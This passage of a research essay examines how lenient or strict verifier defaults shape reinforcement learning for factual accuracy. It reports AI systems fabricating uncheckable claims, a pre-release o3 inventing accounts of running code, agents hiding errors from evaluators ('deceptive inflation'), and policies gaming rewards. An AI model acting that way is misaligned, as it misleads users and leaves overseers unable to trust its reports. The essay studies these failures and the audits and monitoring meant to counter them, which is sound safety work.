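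*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) compared cities instead of courts. The study turned 100 Reddit requests for legal advice into short scenarios, set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked three models from late 2024 for an applicable law. Two lawyers looked up the provisions the models cited.

| City | Answers with any error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
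| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

In the Sydney scenarios, 39% of the answers that cited the federal Fair Work Act contained an error, compared with all 32 answers that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act. Curran and colleagues suggest that the laws of smaller jurisdictions appear less often in training text, though they did not test this. Another possible reason is that California's law is concentrated in fewer statutes, which may have made the right one easier to find. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London.

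Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist. The other errors were in the section number or the content of the provision, which the lawyers could check online. The models were less accurate about Sydney, but they did not resort to citing uncheckable law.

### Finance and medicine

Whether a verifier can check a financial claim depends on what the company must publish and what data the verifier's owner has paid for. Companies listed in the United States have filed accounts in a public online database since 1995. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, notes that data coverage still has gaps for small companies and for issuers outside the English-speaking world. Some data is available only by subscription, such as Bloomberg's service, which costs $24,000 a year and has about 320,000 subscribers according to *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues,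 2025). A verifier without a subscription can't check a figure that those subscribers could look up.

Shah and colleagues also tested models on company revenue, using more than 197,000 questions about 17,621 US-listed companies. They counted a figure as correct if it was within 10% of the true one. For Llama-3-70B, a tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 and the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2. Both could rise because the model gave a figure more often for larger companies. The other three models in the full test showed the same pattern.

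A model that lacks knowledge therefore doesn't always invent an answer. These models gave no figure more often for small companies than for large ones, and they may have made more mistakes about large ones because they had learned enough to attempt an answer. The result may not extend to private companies, which were not in the data.

In medicine, the effect of obscurity depends on the task. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that small models scored between 0.7% and 4.6% on cases of ultra-rare diseases, while a retrieval system scored about 24%. The paper does not claim to separate a disease's rarity from its frequency in training text, because the more common diseases in its test are also more famous. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant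 signs.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that rarity had almost no effect in a different task, assigning codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. How often a model invented a code for a concept had a correlation of only −0.04 with how common the concept was in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. Codes are arbitrary numbers, so models may have had little chance to learn even the common ones. Frequency in hospital records may also be a poor guide to frequency in training text.

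*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests an extreme case of obscurity, using more than 60,000 names and terms that do not exist, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and the legal phrase "contempt bonis". Jung and Gonen combined parts of real terms and discarded any result that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Six widely used models treated these as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% when asked what they meant. Asking what a term means presupposes that it exists, as would asking for a summary of the Vale Harbour ruling.

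The rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3, so models can learn to doubt such questions, but the more cautious models also tended to decline more questions about real things. Jung and Gonen's test for non-existence is a kind of strict default, since it treats a missing record as proof that something doesn't exist. That is reasonable for terms a program has just assembled, but it could wrongly label a small clinic as non-existent because no web page mentions it.

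### Ignorance or a preference for obscurity

In these studies, the researchers chose the subject and measured the errors. A lenient default could instead change which subjects the policy chooses. Suppose a policy is wrong in 20% of its claims about federal cases and 60% of its claims about county court rulings. The verifier catches every federal error, but it can't find county rulings, so it counts all claims about them as supported. During training, the share of claims about county rulings rises from 10% to 30%, while the policy's knowledge stays the same.

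| | 10% county rulings | 30% county rulings |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76% | 68% |
| Accuracy according to the verifier | 82% | 86% |

The policy gets worse while its score improves. A test like Dahl and colleagues' would miss the change because the error rate for each kind of court stays the same. To detect it, a researcher would need to use open prompts, such as a request for an example of a dispute over notice, and record the share of obscure rulings at several stages of training. A second run from the same starting model, with a strict default, would show whether the lenient default was responsible.

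No published study appears to have made this comparison, and the nearest evidence suggests that models favour famous names. When Dahl and colleagues asked models who had written Supreme Court opinions, the models named a small number of justices far too often. Llama 2, for example, favoured Joseph Story, an influential nineteenth-century judge. Goyal's citation policy similarly moved towards famous journals during training. But neither case involved a reward that made obscure claims safer than well-known ones.

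A model can also learn to invent details without any reward from a verifier. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate financial writing, then asked it to summarise texts. When the source contained no absolute amounts, the original model added an invented currency figure in 0.8% of summaries, while the trained versions did so in 90% to 100%. The same figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", appeared in summaries of unrelated texts.

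These inventions were easy to detect. Over the whole test, 82.5% of the summaries from the first trained version contained an invented currency amount, but only 3.8% contained a vaguer unsupported claim, such as a company having "maintained stable debt levels". The model had learned to include the kind of detail found in financial reports, and there was no sign that it favored details that are hard to check.

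Another explanation, from Liang and colleagues, is that models are generally indifferent to truth. They treat unverified claims as one form of this indifference, along with empty rhetoric, weasel words and the misleading use of true statements. They attribute it to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted. An indifferent model would make uncheckable claims wherever they fitted the text, whereas a model that had learned to prefer such claims would steer towards subjects that allow them.

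Repeating a question can reveal a model's ignorance even when no one has a record to check the answer against. Dahl and colleagues asked models twice for the central holding of a case, the legal principle it established. The two answers contradicted each other at least 63% of the time, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that answers were more likely to be correct when the model kept repeating them word for word. But this method works poorly when a model has learned a fixed answer. A policy that had learned a stock story about a county judge could tell it the same way every time, as Li and Liu's models did with their stock figures.

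### Accounts of work that no one saw

Models also make claims about their own work. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often described running Python programs and sometimes claimed to have used a laptop. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and the model gave a number and described testing it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake and said that the original number was lost.

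The user could check the number, which was wrong, but not the story about the copying mistake. The log of the model's tool use would settle such a claim, but the company running the model holds that log. In this case even the log was unnecessary, because the model had no code tool and so could not have run any code. During training, a verifier that receives the log could therefore check claims of this kind much more easily than a claim about an unreported ruling.

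Transluce suggested several possible causes. Some apply to language models in general, such as ordinary hallucination, a tendency to agree with users, and training with tools that were unavailable in the test. Two others, one about incentives and one about missing information, are more specific to reasoning models. Training that rewards only correct final answers may encourage guessing, and it does not discourage false accounts of how the model reached those answers. The system also discards the model's private reasoning after each turn. When a user later asks how the model reached an answer, that reasoning is gone, and the model may fabricate a plausible account. Transluce did not train models to separate the effects of these two causes.

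The model may also be imitating people. A person who writes about testing a prime number may really have used a laptop, so a model's claim to have used one resembles a truthful human account. Imitation would also explain invented details that bring no obvious benefit, such as saying that a task took a weekend when it took seconds.

Evidence on whether models intend to deceive is mixed. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, tasks beyond its ability, such as working out the result of a program by following every step exactly. They report that the model's written reasoning frequently reveals intentional deception on requests like this, and suggest OpenAI's alignment training as a possible cause, among other hypotheses. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes 16 models that ran for dozens to hundreds of hours in a shared online project. The models produced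 many self-serving falsehoods, but AI Digest found no case in which one stated in its reasoning that it would lie and then did so. Halstead and Westover chose requests that tend to bring out the behaviour, which may explain the difference. Rewarding accounts of unseen work without checking them could reinforce false ones whether or not the model intended to deceive.

### Rewarding the appearance of success

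Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback for cases where the evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did. In this kind of training, people compare pairs of outcomes and the system learns a reward from their choices. If the evaluator must guess at the hidden part, training maximises how good the outcomes look to the evaluator instead of how good they are.

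In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. The evaluator reads only the log. If the agent adds a command that suppresses error messages, a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt.

Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation raises the total to 11, and a visible failure lowers it to −4. A hidden failure lowers it to −5, because the evaluator penalizes concealment. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator assigns equal probability to a hidden failure (−5) and no attempt (1), so it values the outcome at −2.

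| Agent's choice | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any errors | (11 − 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | (11 − 5) ÷ 2 = 3.0 | (11 − 2) ÷ 2 = 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore selects the agent that hides errors, although logging them is truly better. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Its definition starts with the overestimation error of a single outcome:

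overestimation error = max(0, value to the evaluator − true value)

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and its average apparent value to the evaluator are both higher. Hiding errors meets both conditions relative to logging them, since it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the average apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. The policy that shifted towards county court rulings also meets it, because the verifier's overestimate of the policy's accuracy grew from 6 to 18 percentage points while the policy's score rose from 82% to 86%.

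The evaluator's guess about a silent log works like a verifier's default. In this example, hiding errors is the better strategy as long as the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below five sixths. A more suspicious evaluator makes honest logging the better choice, but can also make training favour a worse action. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best choice is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point but looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator. Training instead favours trying CUDA with full logging, which is worth −2.5, because the log then rules out a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means losing real value to produce evidence that reassures the evaluator.

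When each outcome always produces the same observation, this kind of training can provably go wrong in only two ways, deceptive inflation and overjustification. If the policy selected for looking best is not truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy looks equally good, it must show at least one of the two.

Better assumptions about what the evaluator sees can help. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning system an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, and it found the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed. In the fourth, the learned policy still hid errors because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to recover the true values. An ideal evaluator who knew exactly how often the policy hid failures would also judge it correctly on average. A fixed default cannot match this because that rate changes during training.

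The theory assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out systems that report their own results, such as an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely reports that they are growing. The invented ruling and o3's account of running code belong to this harder case, because the policy writes the only evidence the evaluator sees.

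## Scoring missing evidence more strictly and auditing what passes

A strict default gives the policy no credit for an invented remark about Edda Marlow. But it also scores true claims as false if the verifier cannot confirm them, so the policy learns to leave many of them out. Partial credit and audits are meant to keep more of these true claims without rewarding invented ones.

### What a strict default removes

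Wang and colleagues designed an all-or-nothing reward under which an answer fails if the reference documents don't support every claim in it. When the policy had to answer from memory, these documents were search results that only the judge received.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 prompts from FActScore and 100 from LongFact, a set of questions on many subjects, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims by web search. In one version of the training, the reward ignored the model's reasoning. In the version they adopted, the model also summarised its reasoning and the judge checked the summary. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, and its last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

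| Test | Training | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | None | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| FActScore | Reasoning ignored | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| FActScore | Summary checked | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | None | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact | Reasoning ignored | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| LongFact | Summary checked | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 | 0.4 |

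Strict scoring did little harm in the biographies, where the model had started with far more wrong claims than right ones. The adopted version wrote half as many claims as the original model but slightly more correct ones. On LongFact, where 90% of the claims were already correct, the same training removed six correct claims per answer along with about two others.

The trained Qwen models declined to answer about 30% of the FActScore questions, and a refusal counts as a fully correct answer on this test. The share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%, so refusals explain part of that rise and could explain most of it.

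The test also credits only claims that a search can confirm, so the table can't show how many true but undocumented claims disappeared. Those claims are counted in the last column, where a decrease looks like an improvement.

Strict scoring also penalizes true claims when the verifier's search fails to find the evidence. If a policy never makes a mistake but the verifier fails to confirm 5% of its claims, an answer with 16 claims passes an all-or-nothing test 44% of the time, and an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time. The policy therefore learns to say less, even though all its claims are accurate. The real failure rate may be much higher than 5%. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, about a third of VeriScore's rejections were mistaken. VeriScore accepted about 35% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. If its error rates from the audit hold for those biographies,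 it rejected roughly 40% of the claims that the evidence supported. This estimate is rough because the audit rates leave out claims on which the two annotators disagreed.

In a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness*, the same group (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured lost content more directly. For each question, they wrote a checklist of the points a good answer should cover. Across four tests, a strict reward raised the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported claim from 21.4% to 41.2%, while coverage of the checklist fell from 0.459 to 0.334.

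Most of that fall in coverage has another cause. About 70% of it comes from one test, biographies written from memory, where coverage collapsed under every reward tested, including one that ignored support. The next table averages the other three tests.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported claim | Coverage of the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25% | 0.48 |
| Strict support only | 55% | 0.43 |
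| Coverage only | 13% | 0.71 |
| Support, coverage and preference combined | 36% | 0.65 |

This model lost a modest amount of coverage. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost more, and its answers shrank so quickly in early runs that the researchers added a penalty for answers too short to judge. Strict training also affected tasks where support hardly matters, such as creative writing, where Qwen's win rate fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

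The combined reward is 0.5 if every claim has support, plus 0.4 times coverage, plus 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. Answers keep much more content under this reward, but it also reopens a loophole, because the first unsupported claim lowers the reward by 0.5 and later ones don't lower it further. An answer that already contains one unsupported claim can therefore add invented details without further penalty.

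*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose training softens strict scoring in another way. The penalty for factual errors grows with the answer's score on the medical task. This should stop a weak model from escaping the penalty by saying almost nothing, but it also means that fabricated claims in poor answers go nearly unpunished.

### Saying that there is no source

Supporters of strict scoring can reply that an honest model can say it doesn't know, or that it has no source, instead of staying silent or making an unsupported claim.

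Training can preserve the habit of saying "I don't know" if the reward scores it above a false answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives correct answers a positive reward, "I don't know" 0 and false answers −1. When a group of sampled responses contains only false answers and refusals, the refusals score above average and training makes them more common. In groups with at least one correct answer, refusals became rarer over training, so the model learned to decline mainly when it could not answer correctly. Under a two-valued reward that scored refusals and false answers the same, refusals almost vanished. The three-valued reward reduced wrong answers on several question-answering benchmarks while keeping accuracy high, according to the summary of *TruthRL*.

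These questions each have one answer. In a biography, the model would have to qualify individual claims, so it matters how the judge scores a qualified claim. The judge that Wang and colleagues used doesn't require support for disclaimers, so it would not penalize "I have no source for Marlow's opinion of the site." But "Marlow reportedly told her brother that the tower stood on the wrong headland, though I can't cite a source" still contains the claim, so the judge should mark it unsupported, and the model would score no better for its honest warning than if it had invented the claim and stated it confidently.

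A designer could exempt claims that carry a warning, but the policy could then exclude any claim from scoring by labelling it. It could raise its score by replacing doubtful dates with labelled rumours. Labelled rumours would still be better than unlabelled inventions, because readers would know which claims to distrust.

The habit of declining may also depend on the prompt. In half of their training prompts, Wang and colleagues told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

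A policy rewarded for admitting that evidence is missing could give up early to collect the reward. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to label statements as true, false or unknown. A proof checker can confirm the first two labels, and a valid proof earns extra reward. An "unknown" answer can earn reward for matching the correct label but never the proof reward, and the system does not treat a failed proof as confirmation that the answer is unknown. Factual training would need a similar rule, because a failed search doesn't establish that a source is missing.

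### When silence is bad news

Two economic models of how a reader should treat missing evidence help show when strictness is fair. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* and Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, both from 1981, consider sellers who know the quality of their goods. A seller can prove the quality at no cost or say nothing, but cannot fake the proof.

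Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are average, they will pay 50. Every seller with goods above 50 then does better by proving their quality, which leaves only the lower half silent, with an average of 25. Sellers above 25 then prove their quality too, and the process continues until buyers correctly assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, because every seller with better goods has proved it.

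A strict default treats the policy's claims the way these buyers treat sellers. It is fair for the kinds of claims that, when true, nearly always leave a record the verifier can find. Claims about film credits, Supreme Court opinions and the annual revenue of listed companies come close to meeting that condition.

Ronald Dye changed one assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Some speakers have no evidence to show, and the audience cannot tell them from speakers who are hiding bad news. If a share u of sellers has no evidence, and quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100, the fair price for silence is

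100 × √u ÷ (1 + √u)

When every seller has evidence (u = 0), buyers pay nothing for goods offered without it, as in the earlier model. When 25% of sellers have no evidence, buyers pay 33. Honest sellers without evidence lose at that price because their goods are worth 50 on average, while sellers hiding bad goods gain because buyers can't tell the two groups apart. Dye's model also applies to a policy whose evidence is an unrecorded conversation or a letter in a private archive, so a strict default scores some honest claims too low.

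A strict verdict is likely to be wrong more often in fields where fewer sources can be opened. Mocan and colleagues' tool found the full text of 86% of references in computer science and physics but only 35% in biomedicine. If 70% of cited claims were true in both groups, and the verifier confirmed every true claim whose source it could open and no false ones, about 40 of every 100 claims in computer science and physics would go unconfirmed, and 10 of those would be true. In biomedicine, about 75 would go unconfirmed, and 45 of those would be true. Treating unconfirmed claims as false would therefore be wrong about a quarter of them in computer science and physics and 60% in biomedicine.

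Much of this unfairness comes from treating two kinds of failed check the same way. Strictness is justified when the verifier opens the right source and the claim isn't there. If the source won't open, the failure provides no evidence about the claim, which is still 70% likely to be true. A verifier that records why each check failed could apply a strict default only where it has read the source.

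However, the 70% would hold only until the policy responded. Milgrom, Grossman and Dye all assume that speakers cannot fake evidence, and in Dye's model whether a speaker has evidence is random. A policy can invent claims and choose subjects on which evidence is scarce. Raising the reward for claims with unopened sources would therefore bring back the incentive to cite sources that the verifier cannot open.

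### Paying the average truth rate

Partial credit is an intermediate option. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, use it in a score for evaluation. Their verifier searches in up to five rounds and labels each claim supported, unsupported or undecidable. The hallucination score, where lower is better, is

(unsupported claims + 0.5 × undecidable claims) ÷ √(all verifiable claims)

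The half weight reflects the mix of undecidable claims. Some were probably accurate but lacked context or were outdated, some concerned matters a web search could not settle, and others combined real facts in plausible ways that no source confirmed.

If this score were used as a training reward, it would discourage adding undecidable claims to an answer, but not replacing unsupported claims with undecidable ones. An answer with 16 claims, four of them unsupported, scores 4 ÷ 4, or 1.0. Adding nine undecidable claims worsens the score to 8.5 ÷ 5, or 1.7. Replacing the four unsupported claims with undecidable ones improves it to 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

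*FARCA* weights the score of each fact in the model's reasoning by the fact's reliability before averaging the scores. A fact with a low weight pulls the average towards zero instead of counting fully for or against the answer.

One seemingly principled option is to reward uncheckable claims at their average truth rate. If an audit finds that 60% of the starting policy's uncheckable claims are true, each one could score 0.6, compared with 1 for a supported claim and 0 for a contradicted one. The starting policy's average reward for these claims would then be the same as if they could all be checked.

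The problem arises during training, because a false uncheckable claim also earns 0.6. If the policy has a 50% chance of getting Marlow's birth year right, that claim earns 0.5 on average, while an invented remark about her lantern room earns 0.6. Suppose the policy wrote 100 uncheckable claims in the original sample, 60 of them true, and now writes another 100 that are all invented. Only 30% of the 200 claims are true, but each one still earns 0.6.

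Re-measuring corrects the rate but leaves the incentive to invent claims. At 0.3, an honest claim gets half the credit it did before, while an invented one still scores higher than any checkable claim with less than a 30% chance of being right. If the reward is a sum, inventing a claim also scores higher than saying nothing. The policy can keep adding false claims, and each new measurement will lower the credit for true ones. A reward based on an average limits padding somewhat better, since a claim worth 0.3 lowers the score of any answer that averages more than that.

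One rate for all fields would also be too coarse, because a policy that receives 0.3 for every uncheckable claim can shift to the field where claims are easiest to invent. The measurements therefore have to be separate for each field, and each one requires someone to find out whether a sample of the claims is true.

### Auditing claims that pass

An auditor with library subscriptions, more time or the patience to write to a court registry can settle some claims that the verifier could not. Besides measuring truth rates, audits can change the incentive itself. Suppose auditors eventually settle a fraction q of the uncheckable claims that the reward lets through, and a claim that proves false loses a penalty P instead of earning the default d. An invented claim then earns, on average,

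(1 − q)d − qP

This falls below zero, the value of leaving the claim out, when

P > (1 − q)d ÷ q

| Share of passed claims settled | Penalty needed at d = 1 | Penalty needed at d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 19.8 |
| 5% | 19 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.6 |

Lowering the default from 1 to 0.2 reduces the penalty needed to deter false claims by as much as auditing several times more claims would. A small default and a moderate penalty work together because the default still gives true claims some reward, while the penalty deters false ones.

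In the formula, q is the probability that the auditors settle a claim, not just examine it. If they examine 10% of claims and settle half of those, q averages 5%. It also varies from claim to claim. Nobody can settle what Marlow said on an unrecorded walk, so q is zero for a claim about that remark, and no penalty will deter the claim. A policy could learn which subjects the auditors can't settle and make more claims about them. On those subjects, only a default score of zero or less removes the incentive.

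Auditors' mistakes do less harm than one might expect from the large penalties. If auditors wrongly reject a share e of the true claims they examine, and the penalty is at the break-even level, a true claim still earns d × (1 − e) on average, or 90% of d when they make one mistake in ten.

A more serious problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel the size of the penalty. Suppose a group has eight answers, identical except that seven leave out the remark about the lantern room and earn 0, while the eighth invents it. If no audit catches the invention, its advantage is about +2.65, whether d is 0.2 or 1. If an audit catches it, its advantage is about −2.65, whether the penalty is 4 or 400. If audits catch 5% of inventions, the average advantage is +2.38, so training reinforces the invention no matter how large the penalty is.

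In practice, other differences between the answers also contribute to the standard deviation. They shrink the small gain from an uncaught invention more than the large loss from a caught one, which restores part of the penalty's effect. A version of GRPO that only subtracts the group average is safer because the break-even formula applies to it directly.

### Why the training record cannot replace audits

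*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, without some outside knowledge of which answers are correct, a developer cannot spot invented claims in the data that training already produces. A developer therefore cannot avoid paying for audits by relying on that data alone.

Their argument compares two imaginary training runs, one in which every answer the verifier accepts is correct and one in which some accepted answers are wrong. Both runs start from the same model with the same verifier and the same random choices, so they draw the same first prompt and the model writes the same answer. The verifier returns the same reward, and the training program makes the same update. Every later step is identical for the same reason, so the records of the two runs match, including the rewards, gradients and model parameters.

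A monitor that reads only the record must give the same result for both runs. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the first run, and if it doesn't, it misses the errors in the second. A correction based only on the record also cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without reducing correct ones, because the record would look the same if the correct and wrong answers were swapped.

The proof concerns guarantees that hold for every possible pattern of errors. Someone with outside knowledge, such as that private remarks are easy to invent, can learn something from a rise in claims about them. A verifier's log can show that claims without evidence have doubled, but not how many of the new ones are false.

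Moya and colleagues also analyse when accepted errors spread. In their simplest example, the model can give one correct answer, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and one that it rejects. Let a be the probability of the correct answer and b the probability of the accepted wrong one. Under plain gradient ascent, the logarithm of b ÷ a changes at the rate

(1 − a − b) × (b − a)

In the earlier lamp example, the KL penalty kept omissions of the year and unrecorded remarks at a ratio of three to one. Without that penalty, the model would shift further toward omissions because they were already more common, even though both accepted answers earn the same reward. A model that began with more remarks than omissions would shift toward remarks.

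The remedy uses audits to find which accepted answers are wrong. It estimates the change in the model's parameters that would make those answers more likely, removes any part of that change that would affect how fast accepted answers increase, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so having fewer wrong ones at the same acceptance rate means having more correct ones.

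Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a task that replaces digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were right. Copying the hint therefore earned the full reward for a wrong answer. Before GRPO, they trained the model on examples that included correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

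| Training | Accepted errors audited | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | None | 2.2% |
| With audit correction | A quarter | 95.2% |
| With audit correction | All | 97.2% |

Ordinary GRPO did this badly while the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers. With the correction, auditing a random quarter of accepted answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them.

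Factual training would be harder. All the errors in this task came from copying a hint, so a few audited examples were representative of the rest, whereas invented biographical details vary much more. The auditor also knew the right answer every time. The theory covers partial audits if every accepted answer has a known probability of being audited, and it weights each audited error by the inverse of that probability. At 5%, the weight is 20, which is also the difference between earning 1 and losing 19 in the penalty formula. Large weights on a few examples make single updates noisy, and Moya and colleagues warn that an individual correction may then fail to oppose the errors. The guarantee does not cover claims that no auditor can settle.

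### A critic that picks the weakest claim

Random audits waste effort on sound claims, so a developer may prefer to send the auditor the most doubtful ones. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to find doubtful claims. The critic reads a biography written by the policy and names the fact it judges most likely to be wrong, and a validator checks only that fact. If the fact fails the check, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed. Training updates both models, so the critic has to adapt as the policy changes.

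This raised factual precision from 0.653 to 0.889 on eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. A method that checked every fact reached 0.867 but needed 5.7 times as many checks. The test covered 50 people, all with Wikipedia pages.

Wu and colleagues also ran a smaller model with a fixed critic. Precision was slightly higher than with a trained critic, 0.825 against 0.817, but this was because the policy made fewer claims. Correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8 with the fixed critic and rose to 21.6 with the trained one. The policy also learned what the fixed critic tended to flag, and soon about 81% of the facts that critic flagged passed the check. With the trained critic, the figure was about 60% by the sixteenth round. A policy would probably learn to evade a fixed audit checklist in the same way.

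It is less clear how the critic treats uncheckable claims. The critic is prompted to look for the "most clearly verifiable factual error", which favors a wrong date over an unrecorded remark. But the validator uses FActScore's test, so it should mark a claim as false if Wikipedia doesn't mention it, and the critic would then earn a point. A trained critic could therefore learn to flag claims that Wikipedia leaves out, whether or not they are true, and the policy would learn to avoid making those claims.

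A lenient validator would reverse the incentive. The critic would never be rewarded for flagging Marlow's remark, so it would learn to ignore such claims, and the policy could make them without risk. In both cases, the critic learns to treat missing evidence the way the validator does. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the critic flagged facts that Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted.

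A critic could still help if an auditor with better access judged the claims it selects, and if neither model earned a reward for an "unsettled" verdict. Estimating the overall truth rate would still require a random sample, because the critic deliberately selects bad claims.

### What to log during training

Developers could track uncheckable claims with little extra work by keeping the verifier's original verdicts. They could give each saved version of the policy the same fixed prompts and record the following.

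| Measure | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| Claims without evidence, as a number and a share | The share rises while the reward rises |
| Reason for the missing evidence | More sources that fail to open, or more empty searches |
| Field and prominence of the subject | Growth in small courts, private companies or little-known people |
| Number of claims and share of refusals | Precision improves only because answers shrink |
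| Score under a lenient and a strict default | The gap between the two scores widens |
| Truth rate in a random audit of uncheckable claims | The rate falls between audits |

Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting factual scores alongside claim counts, refusals, and a score that excludes irrelevant claims. The other measures specifically address uncheckable claims.

Recording the reason for each failure requires at least four labels: the search returned nothing relevant, a source failed to open, the judge read relevant passages that left the claim unsettled, or the program crashed. A jump in crashes calls for a software fix, whereas a steady rise in citations to closed journals could mean that the policy is responding to the reward.

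A rise in undecided claims can come from opinions as well as invented facts. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared finished models and found that Llama 3.1 405B had factual precision similar to or lower than that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They attribute this to the larger model making more subjective statements, which the verifier marked undecidable. Labelling opinions separately would keep them out of the count of undecided claims.

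The web and the search engine also change during a long run. Developers can control for this by rerunning the verifier on the starting model's saved answers at each check. If the share without evidence rises for those answers too, the verifier has changed and the policy may not have.

A sample of 1,000 claims from each version would usually be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of claims without evidence. Claims from the same answer tend to resemble one another, however, so a careful study would use more. Truth rates are harder to measure because each claim takes an auditor's time. If auditors settle 100 randomly chosen claims and find half of them true, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points. A sample of that size would reveal a drop from 60% to 30% but not a slow decline of a few points, and the result applies only to the kinds of claim that auditors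 can settle.
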